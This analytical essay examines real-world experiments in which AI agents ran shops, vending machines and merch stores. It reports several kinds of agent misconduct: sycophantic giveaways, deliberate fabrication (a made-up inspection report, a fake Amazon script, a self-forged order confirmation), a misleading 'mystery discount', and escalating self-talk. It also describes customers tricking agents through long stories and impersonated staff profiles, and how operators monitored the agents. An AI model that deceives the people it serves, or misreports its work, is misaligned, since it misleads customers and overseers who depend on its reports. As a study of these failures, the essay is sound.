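By Sherry's figures, the shop's net worth fell from roughly $1,000 to about $770, a loss of 23%. Most of the loss probably came on one day in April, when, Lewis-Kraus writes, an accidental fire sale of tungsten cubes cut Claudius's net worth by 17%. If the shop was still worth close to $1,000, that was about $170 of the $230. Anthropic also attributes the steepest fall to metal cubes that Claudius bought in bulk and priced below cost. The snack discounts can't have cost nearly as much, though they got more attention.

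Losing money to please people is what both subgoal displacement and trained helpfulness predict. But several of Claudius's decisions were bad for its customers too:

| What Claudius did | Likely effect on profit | Likely effect on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Sold tungsten cubes below cost | Worse | Better |
| Gave discounts and free goods | Worse | Better |
| Passed up $100 for a $15 six-pack | Worse | Worse |
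| Charged $3.00 for Coke Zero beside a fridge that had it free | Worse | Worse |
| Told buyers to pay into an account that did not exist | Worse | Worse |
| Raised the price of Sumo Citrus from $2.50 to $2.95 | Better | Worse |

A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. The sale would have made a profit of $85 before delivery and labour, more than a third of the shop's loss for the month. It would also have pleased the customer, so a wish to please customers cannot explain why Claudius didn't pursue the sale.

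Missing tools don't explain Claudius's reply about Irn-Bru well either. When another employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, Claudius quickly found two suppliers, and a similar search would have found the price of Irn-Bru. The reply was much like what Petersson wanted Claudius to say to ordinary requests, but Claudius gave it to a customer offering more than six times the retail price. Meanwhile, it quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost. Claudius had no consistent rule for deciding which requests to accept. That is mild incoherence, although a simpler description is that it paid little attention to prices.

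The Coke Zero case is similar. Claudius couldn't see the employee fridge, so at first it may have had no information about the competition. A customer then told it, but it kept the price at $3.00. Either it didn't retain the information or it didn't act on it.

Claudius raised the price of the citrus fruit by 18%, the only time that month it raised a price because of high demand. This suggests that it was reluctant to charge more, or that it seldom considered prices unless someone mentioned them. Claudius also told customers to pay into a nonexistent account on the payment app Venmo. This was an ordinary false belief, since Claudius was trying to collect the money.

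### A discount for nearly everyone

Claudius gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. A shop can normally afford a staff discount because it makes its profit on other customers, but an employee pointed out that 99% of Claudius's customers worked at Anthropic.

Suppose 100 people each buy a $3.00 can. At full price, they pay $300. With the discount, the 99 who are staff pay $2.25 and the other pays $3.00, which comes to $225.75. The average discount is 24.75%, so Claudius had cut its prices across the shop by almost a quarter. It would lose money selling staff anything it had marked up by less than a third over cost. To get back to $300 without selling more cans, it would have to raise the list price to about $3.99, and staff would then pay $2.99, one cent less than the original price.

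Claudius replied to the criticism, "You make an excellent point!" and added that having so many customers from Anthropic presented both opportunities and challenges. After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and get rid of discount codes, but within days it was offering the codes again.

Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because the employee had told Claudius the relevant fact and Claudius had agreed. At least three other explanations remain.

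Claudius brought back the discounts soon after a reminder, which is evidence for subgoal displacement, with happy customers as the new goal. But Claudius did not resist the reminder. An agent attached to its customers' happiness could have argued that discounts would pay off later, or dropped the codes and found another way to be generous. Anthropic also has not published any early note in which Claudius decided to use discounts to increase sales. According to Anthropic, customers talked Claudius into many of the codes, and other people then used those discounts to negotiate down prices it had already quoted. The generosity therefore seems to have started with requests rather than a plan.

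Trained helpfulness explains both Claudius's promise to end the discounts and its return to them. Claudius agreed with the employee who thought the discounts were foolish, and a few days later with people who wanted one. On this account, it never had much of a pricing policy, and the price depended on who had written to it last. The explanation would be weaker if Claudius had started offering codes again without being asked. Anthropic's wording, that it returned to "offering them," doesn't rule that out.

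Weak memory probably contributed. Anthropic describes learning and memory as substantial problems in this phase, and if the shop inherited the small context window of Vending-Bench, a few days of Slack messages could easily have pushed the announcement out of it. But forgetting alone doesn't explain why Claudius went back to discounts, since an agent that forgot its whole discount policy would charge the list price. Its training to be helpful is the most likely reason it kept choosing the discount.

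A ban on discounts in the permanent instructions would have helped to distinguish displaced goals from incoherence. Anthropic later found that better prompts reduced unwise discounts, though by then its employees had also grown tired of asking for them.

### Customers who made things up

An agent that cannot remember its promises is easy to cheat. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* quotes Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, on a colleague who tricked Claudius out of $200 by saying that it had already committed to a discount. Graham did not date the trick, and it may have come after phase one. Claudius might have been willing to charge full price but honored the discount because it believed it had promised one.

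Employees also invented discount codes, and Lewis-Kraus reports that one of them got 100% off. A conventional online shop automatically rejects any code that isn't on its list. Claudius had to decide for itself whether to believe the customer, and disbelieving would have meant more or less calling that person a liar. A habitually agreeable model is badly suited to this, so a false belief and trained helpfulness would both have pushed it towards the same mistake.

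One trick gave Claudius a business reason to offer a discount. In a video that Learning Library transcribed, an employee recalls persuading Claudius that they were Anthropic's "preeminent legal influencer." Claudius gave them a 10% discount code for their followers. When someone used the code to buy something expensive, Claudius rewarded the employee with a free tungsten cube.

Paying people to bring in customers is normal marketing, so rewarding an influencer is the closest Claudius came in phase one to pursuing a subgoal for a reason. The reason was bad, because nearly all the customers worked for the same company and could message the shop on Slack, which left few new ones for an influencer to bring in. But the story about followers came from the employee, and Claudius could have accepted it while still trying to make money. An observer could call this displacement only if Claudius kept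 rewarding influencers after receiving evidence that they brought in no extra sales.

### Tungsten cubes and a concierge

Claudius's two side projects also started with customers. An engineer asked for a one-inch cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, partly as a joke. Other employees then wanted cubes too, and Claudius began to describe the products as "specialty metal items." Another employee suggested that it take advance orders for unusual goods instead of just responding to requests for what to stock. Claudius announced the new service on Slack as the "Custom Concierge."

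Selling metal cubes was a reasonable way to make money, even for a snack shop. People wanted them and couldn't get them free from the fridge next door. Anthropic calls them potentially high-margin items, and the shop later made a profit on some types. Claudius was told to stock popular products and allowed to stock unusual ones, so it had not strayed from its job by selling cubes.

Claudius quoted prices for the cubes without doing any research, so it made some offers below cost without knowing they would lose money. Buying the cubes is harder to excuse, because a buyer normally learns the supplier's price before paying it. Claudius may have treated its earlier quotes as binding, or it may have lost track of them. It also lacked the improved inventory system of the second phase, so it could have sold the cubes later without noticing the loss. The fire sale is therefore better evidence of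 careless pricing than of a wish to give cubes away.

The concierge service made even more sense, because a shop that buys only what people have already ordered is less likely to end up with unsold stock, like the mouldering bag of potatoes in the fridge when Lewis-Kraus visited in May. Collecting the money first would have been safer still, but Claudius didn't get a tool for making payment links until the next phase.

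So both projects could have served the assigned goal, and neither shows that Claudius had replaced it. They do show that Claudius let its customers decide what to stock, whereas the founders wanted an entrepreneur that would decide by looking at its sales. The concierge service made this company policy. Fetching whatever people ask for is a natural business for a model trained as an assistant, and it would have been a decent one if Claudius had checked its costs.

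### The blue blazer and the red tie

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius replied irritably and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services."

Lewis-Kraus gives more of the exchange. Several customers had complained about orders that never came, and Claudius emailed the management of Andon Labs to report an employee's "concerning behavior" and unprofessional tone. It said it had also phoned the company's main office. Backlund replied that Claudius seemed to have hallucinated the call, since the company didn't have a main office. Claudius then claimed to have signed their first contract in person at Andon Labs, at 742 Evergreen Terrace, which is the family's address in *The Simpsons*.

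On the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders "in person," wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius was alarmed and tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team.

Then Claudius realized that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting with security, which never happened, at which it learned that it had been modified as an April Fool's joke to believe it was a real person. Nobody had planned such a joke. After giving this explanation to the puzzled employees, Claudius stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

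Anthropic says it doesn't understand what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It mentions that Claudius had discovered some slightly deceptive parts of the set-up, such as communicating with people through Slack when its instructions had said email. An agent that finds a mistake in its instructions has some reason to doubt the rest of them, but Anthropic doesn't claim this was the cause. Seven months later, CBS News asked Graham how Claudius could have come to think it was wearing a tie. He answered, "we just genuinely don't know."

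*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a partial explanation. It argues that a language model bases its assistant character on characters in its training text. Many of those are human, so the model sometimes plays the assistant as a literal human being. The paper's examples include the blazer and OpenAI's o3, which has claimed to run code on its own MacBook. The theory fits the details, since in most writing someone who owns a shop, signs contracts and complains about rude suppliers has a body and wears clothes. The address from *The Simpsons* fits too. But Claudius had owned the shop since mid-March, and the theory doesn't explain why it began claiming to be human that night.

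Subgoal displacement is a poor fit for the episode because Claudius was still trying to get its shelves restocked and its orders delivered, and no rival goal appears. False belief fits the beginning of the episode, because complaining to the management would have been reasonable if Sarah had existed and a supplier's employee had denied it.

The later stages are harder to explain that way, because correcting a false belief should help. In the simulation, Gemini 2.0 Flash went back to selling snacks after it noticed one correct date on an email. Claudius responded to each correction by making up something new, and it recovered through another false belief. It also can't have forgotten that it was a digital agent simply by losing the text, because that statement was in its permanent instructions. For about a day, Claudius made claims that contradicted those instructions and promised deliveries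 it could not make. This behavior was incoherent, though it was brief and left the shop intact.

It also happened only once, and nobody can start Claudius again on 31 March to see whether Sarah comes back.

### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic thought many of Claudius's commercial mistakes came from inadequate scaffolding, meaning it needed more careful instructions and better tools. Anthropic also speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made Claudius far too willing to grant requests, and Petersson told Latent Space much the same.

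Anthropic proposed remedies that fit these causes fairly closely. For the discounts, it suggested stronger prompts and regular, structured reflection on how the business was doing. For the cubes, it suggested better search tools, which would make costs easier to check. Customer-management software, which records every dealing with each customer, would help with memory and might also have exposed the person who claimed a promise that Claudius never made. In the longer term, Anthropic suggested reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, to teach it to make sound business decisions and avoid bad ones such as selling the cubes at a loss.

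Anthropic concluded that AI middle managers were plausibly on the horizon, because an AI manager need not be perfect if it can match human performance at a lower cost. Anthropic sells the model, so it has an interest in believing that the faults are easy to fix. Still, most of the fixes are specific enough to test, and a price check seems likely to solve the problem with the cubes. The Irn-Bru case is less encouraging, because Claudius did nothing about a customer's $100 offer even though it had a search tool and a goal of making a profit.

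Later models provide some evidence for the training part of the explanation. Petersson says that Claudius dates from before reinforcement learning "really took off," and that newer models, which have had more of it, behave less like assistants. If the habit of saying yes faded when the training changed, training is a likely source of it. But the newer models are also more capable in general, and might turn down a bad deal simply because they had worked out the cost.

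## Summer 2025: customer scores and escalating language in seven office machines

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and firms close to the industry. It had also taken the experiment to xAI, the developer of the Grok models. The machines worked much like Anthropic's shop, with one agent or a small team in charge, and Andon Labs had tried six language models in them. More than 500 people had used the machines, and sales had passed $14,000, or about $2,000 a machine.

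None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, although Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in. The agents used their tools well and managed small tasks, but they were poor at planning and judgement. Andon Labs called all of them very sycophantic, meaning they flattered customers and gave in to them. They often gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to. Agents with those instructions can't simply have assumed that discounts were part of the job, though they may have lost the instructions from their context windows. Trained helpfulness and a displaced goal would both push an agent to break the ban, so breaking it isn't evidence for one over the other.

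### Monitoring agents that people want to fool

Andon Labs staff could still read almost every conversation with a customer, but not all of the agents' other output, such as their reasoning, tool calls and messages to each other, so they used other language models to check it. Some of these models read short, overlapping stretches of messages as they appeared and flagged anything plainly harmful. This was cheap, but a few messages often weren't enough to show whether an agent was telling the truth. Andon Labs therefore also exported much longer stretches of the history from time to time and had a reasoning model search them for misbehaviour.

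Andon Labs used two other measures to try to expose the agents' goals. It prompted each agent every day to reflect on its goals and actions. It also let the agents write private notes, which they were told nobody else would see, although Andon Labs monitored them. These records are close to what an investigator would need to identify a displaced goal. But Andon Labs published only eight examples, some shortened, without the daily reflections or any count of how often each fault occurred.

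The customers' behavior also limits the evidence. At every location, usually several people a day tried to trick the agent or make it misbehave. Andon Labs welcomed this as free safety testing and accepted that it made the experiment less realistic, though its founders disagreed about how much. On The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson suggests that the simulation was probably closer to an ordinary vending business than a machine in an AI company's office was, while Backlund expects people to tease any agent they can chat with. Backlund adds that the agents usually resisted tricks that took one or two messages, but a story built up over ten or more always seemed to work.

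The examples can show what an agent does under steady pressure from people who enjoy its mistakes, but not how often it would do the same thing unprovoked. The pressure also makes persistence less reliable as a test for displacement. If customers bring up the same silly idea every day, the agent will seem to pursue it persistently, even if it would have dropped the idea without their prompting.

### Happy Hour

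In one office, a customer asked the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, to include a trust score and a business score in every message. Its messages then began with a customer's name and two scores out of 10. The agent also launched a Happy Hour to increase sales, pricing everything at $1, including expensive special orders.

A customer whom Andon Labs calls Adam asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was on the menu. The agent said yes, for $1. It added the truck to his order of a $10 bundle and three tungsten cubes at $1 each, and announced a new total of $14 and a "LEGENDARY business impact."

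Another customer, Mark, couldn't find anything he wanted in stock and asked to buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A third customer, Ben, then said he would buy 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. At first the agent read this as $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been an interest-free loan from Ben to the shop. Ben asked it to do the math correctly. The agent apologised, calculated that 1,000 credits of $50 came to $50,000, and called the deal an incredible investment that would bring in "massive capital."

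It didn't bring in any. Moments later, the agent let Ben pay the $1,000 out of the credits he was buying:

| Step | Credit Ben holds | Cash from Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ben orders 1,000 credits of $50 for $1,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| He pays the $1,000 with the credits | $49,000 | $0 |
| He pays for $13 of Happy Hour orders with the credits | $48,987 | $0 |

Andon Labs counts this as a direct loss of $49,000, about three and a half times the seven machines' total sales. Strictly, it was a debt, and its size depended on what the credits could buy. At ordinary prices, the shop owed Ben goods worth $48,987. But the agent had already let him spend credits on Happy Hour orders, where items cost $1 each, so he could have claimed another 48,987 items, including trucks.

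The agent later reported to Andon Labs that the Happy Hour goods would cost about $493,345, against revenue of $40. Six Cybertrucks, at around $80,000 each at the time, would account for nearly all of that cost, though Andon Labs hasn't published the full list of orders.

In the same message, the agent called Ben's $1,000 a "major cash injection," gave the shop's balance as about $1,001 and warned of bankruptcy without his investment. This conflicts with the earlier exchange, in which Ben paid with credit. Because credit adds no cash, the shop had only about $1 if the balance included his $1,000, and otherwise it already had the $1,001 without him. The published conversation is incomplete, so Ben may have paid in cash later, but the shop would then have owed him another $1,000 of credit. The agent did not include the debt to Ben in its list of problems.

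### Was the agent chasing its scores?

Andon Labs thought the agent seemed far more focused on the trust and business scores than on profit. That would make Happy Hour a clear case of an agent chasing a proxy metric. The later message somewhat supports this, because it began with "massive customer loyalty and trust" and ratings of 9 to 10, and mentioned the half a million dollars after them.

The scores themselves support it less well. The agent awarded them, so if it had wanted high numbers it could have typed 10 out of 10 without selling anything. Ben already had full marks on both scores before he asked for the sum to be redone, so giving him another $49,000 of credit couldn't raise them. The agent also applied no obvious standard. Adam had a $14 order and got 6 for business, while Mark, who had only asked about buying credit, got 9. It isn't even clear whether "trust" meant the customer's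 trust in the shop or the shop's trust in the customer, and an agent optimizing a score would presumably have kept better track of what it measured.

The scores also came from a customer. The agent may have come to read them as a sign of loyalty, which would help sales, but no published message shows it adopting them for that reason.

Happy Hour itself is a better candidate for subgoal displacement, because the agent started it to drive sales. Shops often sell a few things at a loss to bring people in, and they limit how many. This agent applied the price to everything, with no limit, and then extended it to credit. Mark had asked only whether he could buy some, and the agent came up with the 98% discount by itself. Trained helpfulness explains why an agent grants a request, but not why it offers much more than the customer wanted. The agent seems to have continued the promotion after it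 had stopped making commercial sense.

But the agent didn't pursue the promotion's purpose competently either. It told Ben that his money was exactly what the shop needed for its cash flow, which is a sensible reason to sell credit. An agent pursuing cash would have made sure to collect the $1,000. Letting Ben pay with credit pleased him, but it didn't help the shop's cash flow or profit, and it couldn't raise his scores, which were already at their maximum. The agent also seems to have confused money it owed with money it had, since it called his payment a "brilliant business move."

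Other agents in the offices also handled money badly. In The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson recalls one that tried to buy five items for about $500 each when it had roughly $1,600. When the purchase failed, the agent bought three and kept about $100. Backlund says the models have little notion of saving money for later. An agent with this weakness could ruin a promotion while still trying to make a profit.

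Happy Hour therefore looks like a promotion that began as a way to make a profit and that the agent took to absurd lengths because it was compliant and understood debt poorly. Its goal may have been partly displaced, with attracting orders coming to matter more than making money on them. The customer scores probably reflected the agent's eagerness to please more than a target it was pursuing.

### A question about viability

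Someone, probably a customer called Craig, eventually asked the agent whether Happy Hour was financially viable. The agent described Craig as a trusted advisor who had warned it. It then wrote its message to Andon Labs, headed as an urgent financial alert, with the costs, the revenue and the risk of bankruptcy. It asked whether it should revise the orders and how to balance customer relationships against financial viability. In the end it cancelled orders from the Happy Hour.

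When asked about viability, the agent added up its costs, recognised that it was close to insolvency and took back bargains that customers had enjoyed. If pleasing customers had fully replaced profit as its goal, it would probably have defended Happy Hour or been indifferent. Its response is better evidence than Claudius's promise to end discount codes, because Claudius could make that promise without disappointing anyone. The episode also fits Andon Labs' general finding that such reminders are an effective "counterweight" to customers' demands.

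The agent therefore still had access to the goal, which had been displaced only superficially. In The Cognitive Revolution, Petersson says that a model can identify an action as bad or illegal when asked directly, but fails to do so when somebody tricks it into taking the action. On that view, Craig's question worked because it made the agent evaluate the sale instead of carrying it out.

There are reasons for caution. An agent that gives in to customers will also give in to a customer who has doubts. Andon Labs hasn't published its reply to the alert, so it may have just told the agent to cancel the orders. There is also no account of the following week, when a relapse would have shown up. Finally, the agent's question treated customer relationships as something to weigh against the shop's survival, and the agent would not have needed to ask it if it still saw those relationships purely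 as a means to profit.

The word "counterweight" also implies that something keeps pushing the other way. *Drift No More?* offers a simple model of this. In that paper, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had language models play shoppers and airline passengers with fixed goals. They measured drift at each turn as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for its next words and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, that had the goal in view. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. In their model, drift at the next turn equals drift now, plus a systematic tendency and some random noise, minus the effect of any reminder:

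D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Drift levels off where these forces balance. Reminders lower that level but don't bring it to zero. For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, Dongre and colleagues estimated that two reminders reduced it from 20.4 to 17.6, about 14%. In some conversations, drift fell immediately after a reminder and then began rising again. A vending agent whose customers ask for favours all day would be under similar pressure, and its owner would have to keep reminding it.

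The content of the reminder also seems to matter. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 conversations in which models played students with ADHD and tended to show fewer symptoms as they talked. A general reminder to stay in character reduced this drift by 22–27%, and repeating the whole character description reduced it by 35–38%. A second model that monitored the conversation and wrote instructions about the particular behaviours that had faded reduced it by 87%.

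Playing a student is different from running a shop, and the most successful method differed from the others in several ways. Still, the result suggests why Craig's question might have worked where a general prompt had not. Craig asked about one specific promotion, and answering him required looking up the price of a Cybertruck. The daily message about goals, if that office was already using it, had not prevented Happy Hour.

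### Algorithms from MIT and a $5 MacBook

Customers also led agents to pursue new lines of business. One customer pretended to have a budget of $1 million and asked for new algorithms for processing language. The agent, again running on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote an email to an industry programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It described its vending business as a services company developing an "algorithm sourcing service" to link university research with commercial clients. A human reviewer stopped the email.

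Andon Labs presents this as a failure to understand what is reasonable for a small vending business, which it was. But if the customer had been real, the plan might have been a good way to make money. A 2% commission on $1 million is $20,000, more than all seven machines had taken in sales. The agent pursued profit, or at least the customer's order, based on a false belief about the customer. Checking whether the customer had the money would have been a better remedy than reminding the agent of its goal.

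A flaw in the scaffold produced a similar mistake. The agents saw only people's names on Slack, so some users copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and got an agent to agree to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The agent presumably treated the requests as instructions from its managers. No one got a laptop, because a human still had to approve the purchase.

Another agent created its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman. Andon Labs gives no further details, so the episode is hard to classify. A board that gave good advice could have served the business, as Craig did with his question about Happy Hour. The agent could also have been flattering a regular customer, or imitating a corporation for no purpose. It would help to know whether the agent ever consulted its chairman.

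### A tool, a team and an inspection that didn't exist

The agents occasionally gave customers false information, for example about the status of a special order. This was usually unintentional, because the facts had dropped out of the context window or the agents had not checked them, and they apologised when corrected. In several cases, however, an agent invented something and defended it.

Backlund from Andon Labs asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it was using Amazon. The agent replied that it had an internal script that logged in with saved credentials, filled a shopping cart and stopped before the final purchase. No such script existed. When Backlund asked for the script's name, the agent made one up and listed the inputs the script accepted. Backlund accused the agent of lying and mentioned that Andon Labs might replace its model or shut it down. The agent offered to share product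 links instead of preparing carts, but didn't admit that it had never prepared any.

Andon Labs sees a pattern of agents inventing things to please customers. That fits the start of this exchange better than the end, when the agent was clearly annoying the person it was talking to and a confession would have pleased him more. In The Cognitive Revolution, Backlund describes another tendency, in which an agent makes up a story and then looks for ways to justify it. One agent claimed to have met a friend at an international snack conference. When customers suggested inviting the friend to speak, it said the two had only chatted briefly and it wouldn't feel comfortable asking. Another claimed to have placed an order. When Andon Labs asked for proof, the agent emailed itself a fake confirmation and forwarded it.

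Petersson told gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, that he was worried about fair prices and asked who on its team was responsible for them. The model invented a pricing team with four roles. When he asked for the team members' names, it wrote in its reasoning that it should not fabricate real names, then listed four invented ones and sent them to him.

On another occasion he asked the same model for the latest monthly safety inspection, which didn't exist. Its reasoning went back and forth over whether it was allowed to make up data. It considered admitting that it didn't have the document, but decided that the user was persistent and wanted content. It then sent him a made-up link and a summary that reported no fire hazards, and claimed to have emailed him the file.

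A false belief can't explain the inspection report, because the model wrote in its reasoning that it had no file. Subgoal displacement doesn't fit well either. The published reasoning never mentions sales, loyalty or profit, so there is no sign that satisfying Petersson began as a means to another goal. The model treated his message as a request that needed an answer, as its training as an assistant would lead it to do. Petersson also worded his questions as if the team and the document existed, so an honest answer would have contradicted him.

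In a short post about these findings, Andon Labs (2025) called them examples of "deliberate deception." Its founders were less certain in their interview with The Cognitive Revolution that summer. Petersson said their monitoring had found nothing concerning, and Backlund said deception was hard to tell from forgetfulness or hallucination. The inspection report best supports the description "deliberate deception," because the model's available reasoning shows it weighing the lie. With the Amazon tool, nobody outside Andon Labs can see whether the model knew it was making the story up.

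### The "nuclear payment" crisis

One office had a team of three agents: two handled daily operations, and the third acted as their chief executive. All the published messages from this team came from Claude Sonnet 4. The agents' messages to each other were longer and less professional than their messages to customers. When a customer suggested selling gym passes, an operations agent announced it was "EXECUTING IMMEDIATELY" and predicted over $500 a month at no risk. The chief executive replied that this would transform the empire.

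Andon Labs calls this tendency escalation. The agents' language becomes more grandiose as they respond to each other or to their own earlier messages. In extreme cases, they convince themselves that matters are so urgent that they stop using their tools efficiently.

In the worst published example, some customers wanted refunds, which Andon Labs staff had to process by hand, and the staff didn't respond for a while. After about half an hour, the chief executive was writing to itself in capital letters about an "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT AUTHORITY APOCALYPSE." It declared that the payment system was permanently blocked and the empire's foundation destroyed. It also created many practically meaningless notes and tasks in the same style.

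The agent was right that nobody was answering and that it couldn't issue refunds. It could have told the customers that their money would come when the staff returned, and then gone back to other work. A refund can be a useful subgoal, because customers who get their money back may return, but the agent's notes and tasks did nothing to obtain one. By that stage the agent was incoherent, even though its style was consistent. The breakdown resembles those in the first simulation, where an agent also wrote more and more about an obstacle it couldn't remove. Claude 3.5 Haiku had escalated to "nuclear" legal threats without a second agent to encourage it.

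A small bias can have a large effect if each reply builds on the last. If every message is 5% more intense than the one before, intensity increases more than elevenfold after 50 messages (1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 11.5). *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions such amplification as a possible reason why copies of Claude, left to talk to each other, drift into mutual gratitude and spiritual language. A customer asking where their crisps are would interrupt this drift, but another agent trained in the same way tends to join in.

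In their own experiment, Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. Copies of the same model settled into a recognisable style, whatever the topic. Different models influenced each other unequally when paired. Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly towards its style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easy to influence. This supports the idea that agents shape each other's language, but it doesn't show that the language must keep getting more extreme, because the conversations settled down.

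In a related explanation, Petersson suggests in Latent Space that when agents talk among themselves for hours, their own messages fill the context window and crowd out outside information, so they revert to the behavior they learned in training. He was describing later exchanges at Anthropic's shop, including some about "eternal transcendence," but the office team had the same problem. If he is right, a chief executive running on the same model would do little to discipline the other agents, and regular sales figures would help more.

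### Talk of empire

Andon Labs looked for power-seeking in the agents' actions and found very few signs of it, although an agent that writes about its empire and its nuclear authority sounds as if it wants power. The agents tried to enter new markets and win customers, as any growing business would. None collected sensitive information about customers or refused maintenance or a shutdown. In the team of three, the operations agents worked under the chief executive for months without trying to overrule it or bypass its decisions.

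The word "empire" may have come from Andon Labs. Backlund says on The Cognitive Revolution that the company once told a chief executive agent to build a vending empire and to be evil and extremely efficient. If this was the agent in the payment crisis, it was repeating part of its instructions. In a later experiment, described in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) found a similar gap between extreme language and harmful behaviour. They reported that models gave safer answers after drifting into spiritual talk.

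However, the agents had few opportunities to seize anything. Humans had to approve large purchases and reviewed at least some outgoing emails. An agent that wanted more power would have had to get past these checks or persuade someone to remove them. None tried, which is mildly reassuring. When Backlund threatened to shut GPT-5 down, it kept up its story about the shopping cart but didn't try to protect itself in any other way, which is also mildly reassuring.

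## June to November 2025: agents run merchandise stores and a start-up

Andon Labs built the scaffold for every real shop described so far, so its software could have caused some of the failures. Two experiments that began in June 2025 had different owners and scaffolds. In the AI Village, four agents competed to sell merchandise online. At HurumoAI, the journalist Evan Ratliff gave five agents jobs in a start-up and hoped they would run it by themselves.

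### Four online stores

The organisation Sage runs the AI Village and reports on it through a website, AI Digest. Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access and a Google account, and all the agents share a group chat. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* explains that the agents can in principle do anything a person can do on a computer. However, they had to click through ordinary websites, which the models of that summer did badly.

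On 26 June 2025, the organisers gave the agents a new goal: "Create your own merch store. Whichever agent's store makes the most profit wins!" The agents ran for two hours each weekday, about 31 hours in all. On 16 July Adam, one of the organisers, looked through their accounts at Printful, a company that prints designs on T-shirts and other goods. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) gives his tally:

| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit | Profit per order |
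|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 | $5.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 | $8.50 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 | $4.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 | $5.50 |

All four agents made money, which Claudius had failed to do that spring, but they had very few ways to lose any. They held no stock, because Printful makes an item only after somebody orders it, and they had no advertising budget. Printful's website also blocked at least one price that would have lost money. Just after the contest, Gemini tried to sell shirts for less than Printful charged to make them, and it reported a bug when the button to continue would not work.

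Revenue is also a poor measure of how well the agents ran their stores, because many of the customers were fans of the Village. In 2026, more capable agents raised $510 for charity, compared with about $2,000 the year before. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* attributes the drop mainly to a less enthusiastic audience.

Three of the four agents did not know how many orders they had. o3 thought it had none, Gemini thought its store was a "ghost town," and Opus misread its dashboard. These mistakes make it harder to argue that they knowingly gave up profit for something else.

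### Helping rivals and believing viewers

In the first week, the agents put a surprising amount of work into helping their competitors. They wrote troubleshooting guides, set up shared folders and passed on technical fixes, according to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that piece, and it contains mistakes. For example, it says Gemini never listed a product and o3 sold nothing, but Adam found orders in both agents' accounts.

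The sharing looks like a habit from earlier goals. The agents had previously worked together to raise money for charity, and AI Digest notes that they tended to write coordination documents then too, instead of fundraising. So they probably didn't start writing these documents to profit from T-shirts. On 3 July the agents learned that they were competing individually and had no money for advertisements, and they switched to promoting their own stores. They still passed on some fixes, but most of their behavior changed once they understood the rules, which would be odd if cooperation had replaced profit as their goal.

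Viewers could write in the chat at first, and they posted made-up market news. They claimed that squirrel merchandise was up 225%, that a presidential decree had subsidised Japanese bears and that goldfish had surged by 9,872%. Gemini dropped its planned design, a neural network blooming like a flower, and drew a bear in the style of a Japanese woodblock print. In AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, Gemini calls this "the only logical move." It would have been reasonable if the demand had been real. Like the agent that tried to source algorithms from MIT, Gemini was pursuing sales based on a false belief that somebody had given it for fun.

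The organisers then closed the chat to the public to see how the agents would manage without advice. This removed the trolls but also a good deal of help. Viewers had been solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. When Opus spent more than 75 minutes on a button that seemed broken, a viewer had worked out that it couldn't open its store because the name it had chosen was too long.

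Opus went on to publish over 25 promotional articles on Telegraph, a site that lets anyone post without verifying an email address. Some advertised a "mystery discount" of 38.5%. o3 went through Opus's checkout, found no discount and published an article saying so. Opus then presented that article as part of the mystery. Writing articles was a plausible subgoal for a store with no advertising budget, and Opus won the contest, so displacement describes this poorly. The discount may have begun as a misunderstanding, but Opus kept hinting at it after o3 published its test, which looks more like pursuing the goal literally and dropping honesty as a limit.

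### Gemini's message in a bottle

Gemini spent most of two weeks reporting that its computer was failing. It described an unresponsive "Publish" button, a paint program that opened whenever it tried to proceed, and a home directory it could no longer reach. On 9 July it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help."

The organisers traced most of these faults to Gemini itself, which tended to click in the wrong place, fill in forms incorrectly and then blame the system. The one real problem had been with the software that connected it to a terminal. Gemini also believed it was more cut off than it was. It had already emailed the organisers' helpdesk and ignored the reply, and according to them its store had been open for about a week.

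The message suggests that Gemini's goal had not changed. Carrigan's *The coming deluge of desperate messages from trapped LLMs* quotes a longer passage in which Gemini writes that it is "completely unable to compete" and that its competitors are pulling further ahead. An agent that no longer aimed to compete would have had no reason to mention its competitors. A false belief explains the message better than a changed goal does, and it also explains why Gemini looked for help outside the usual channels.

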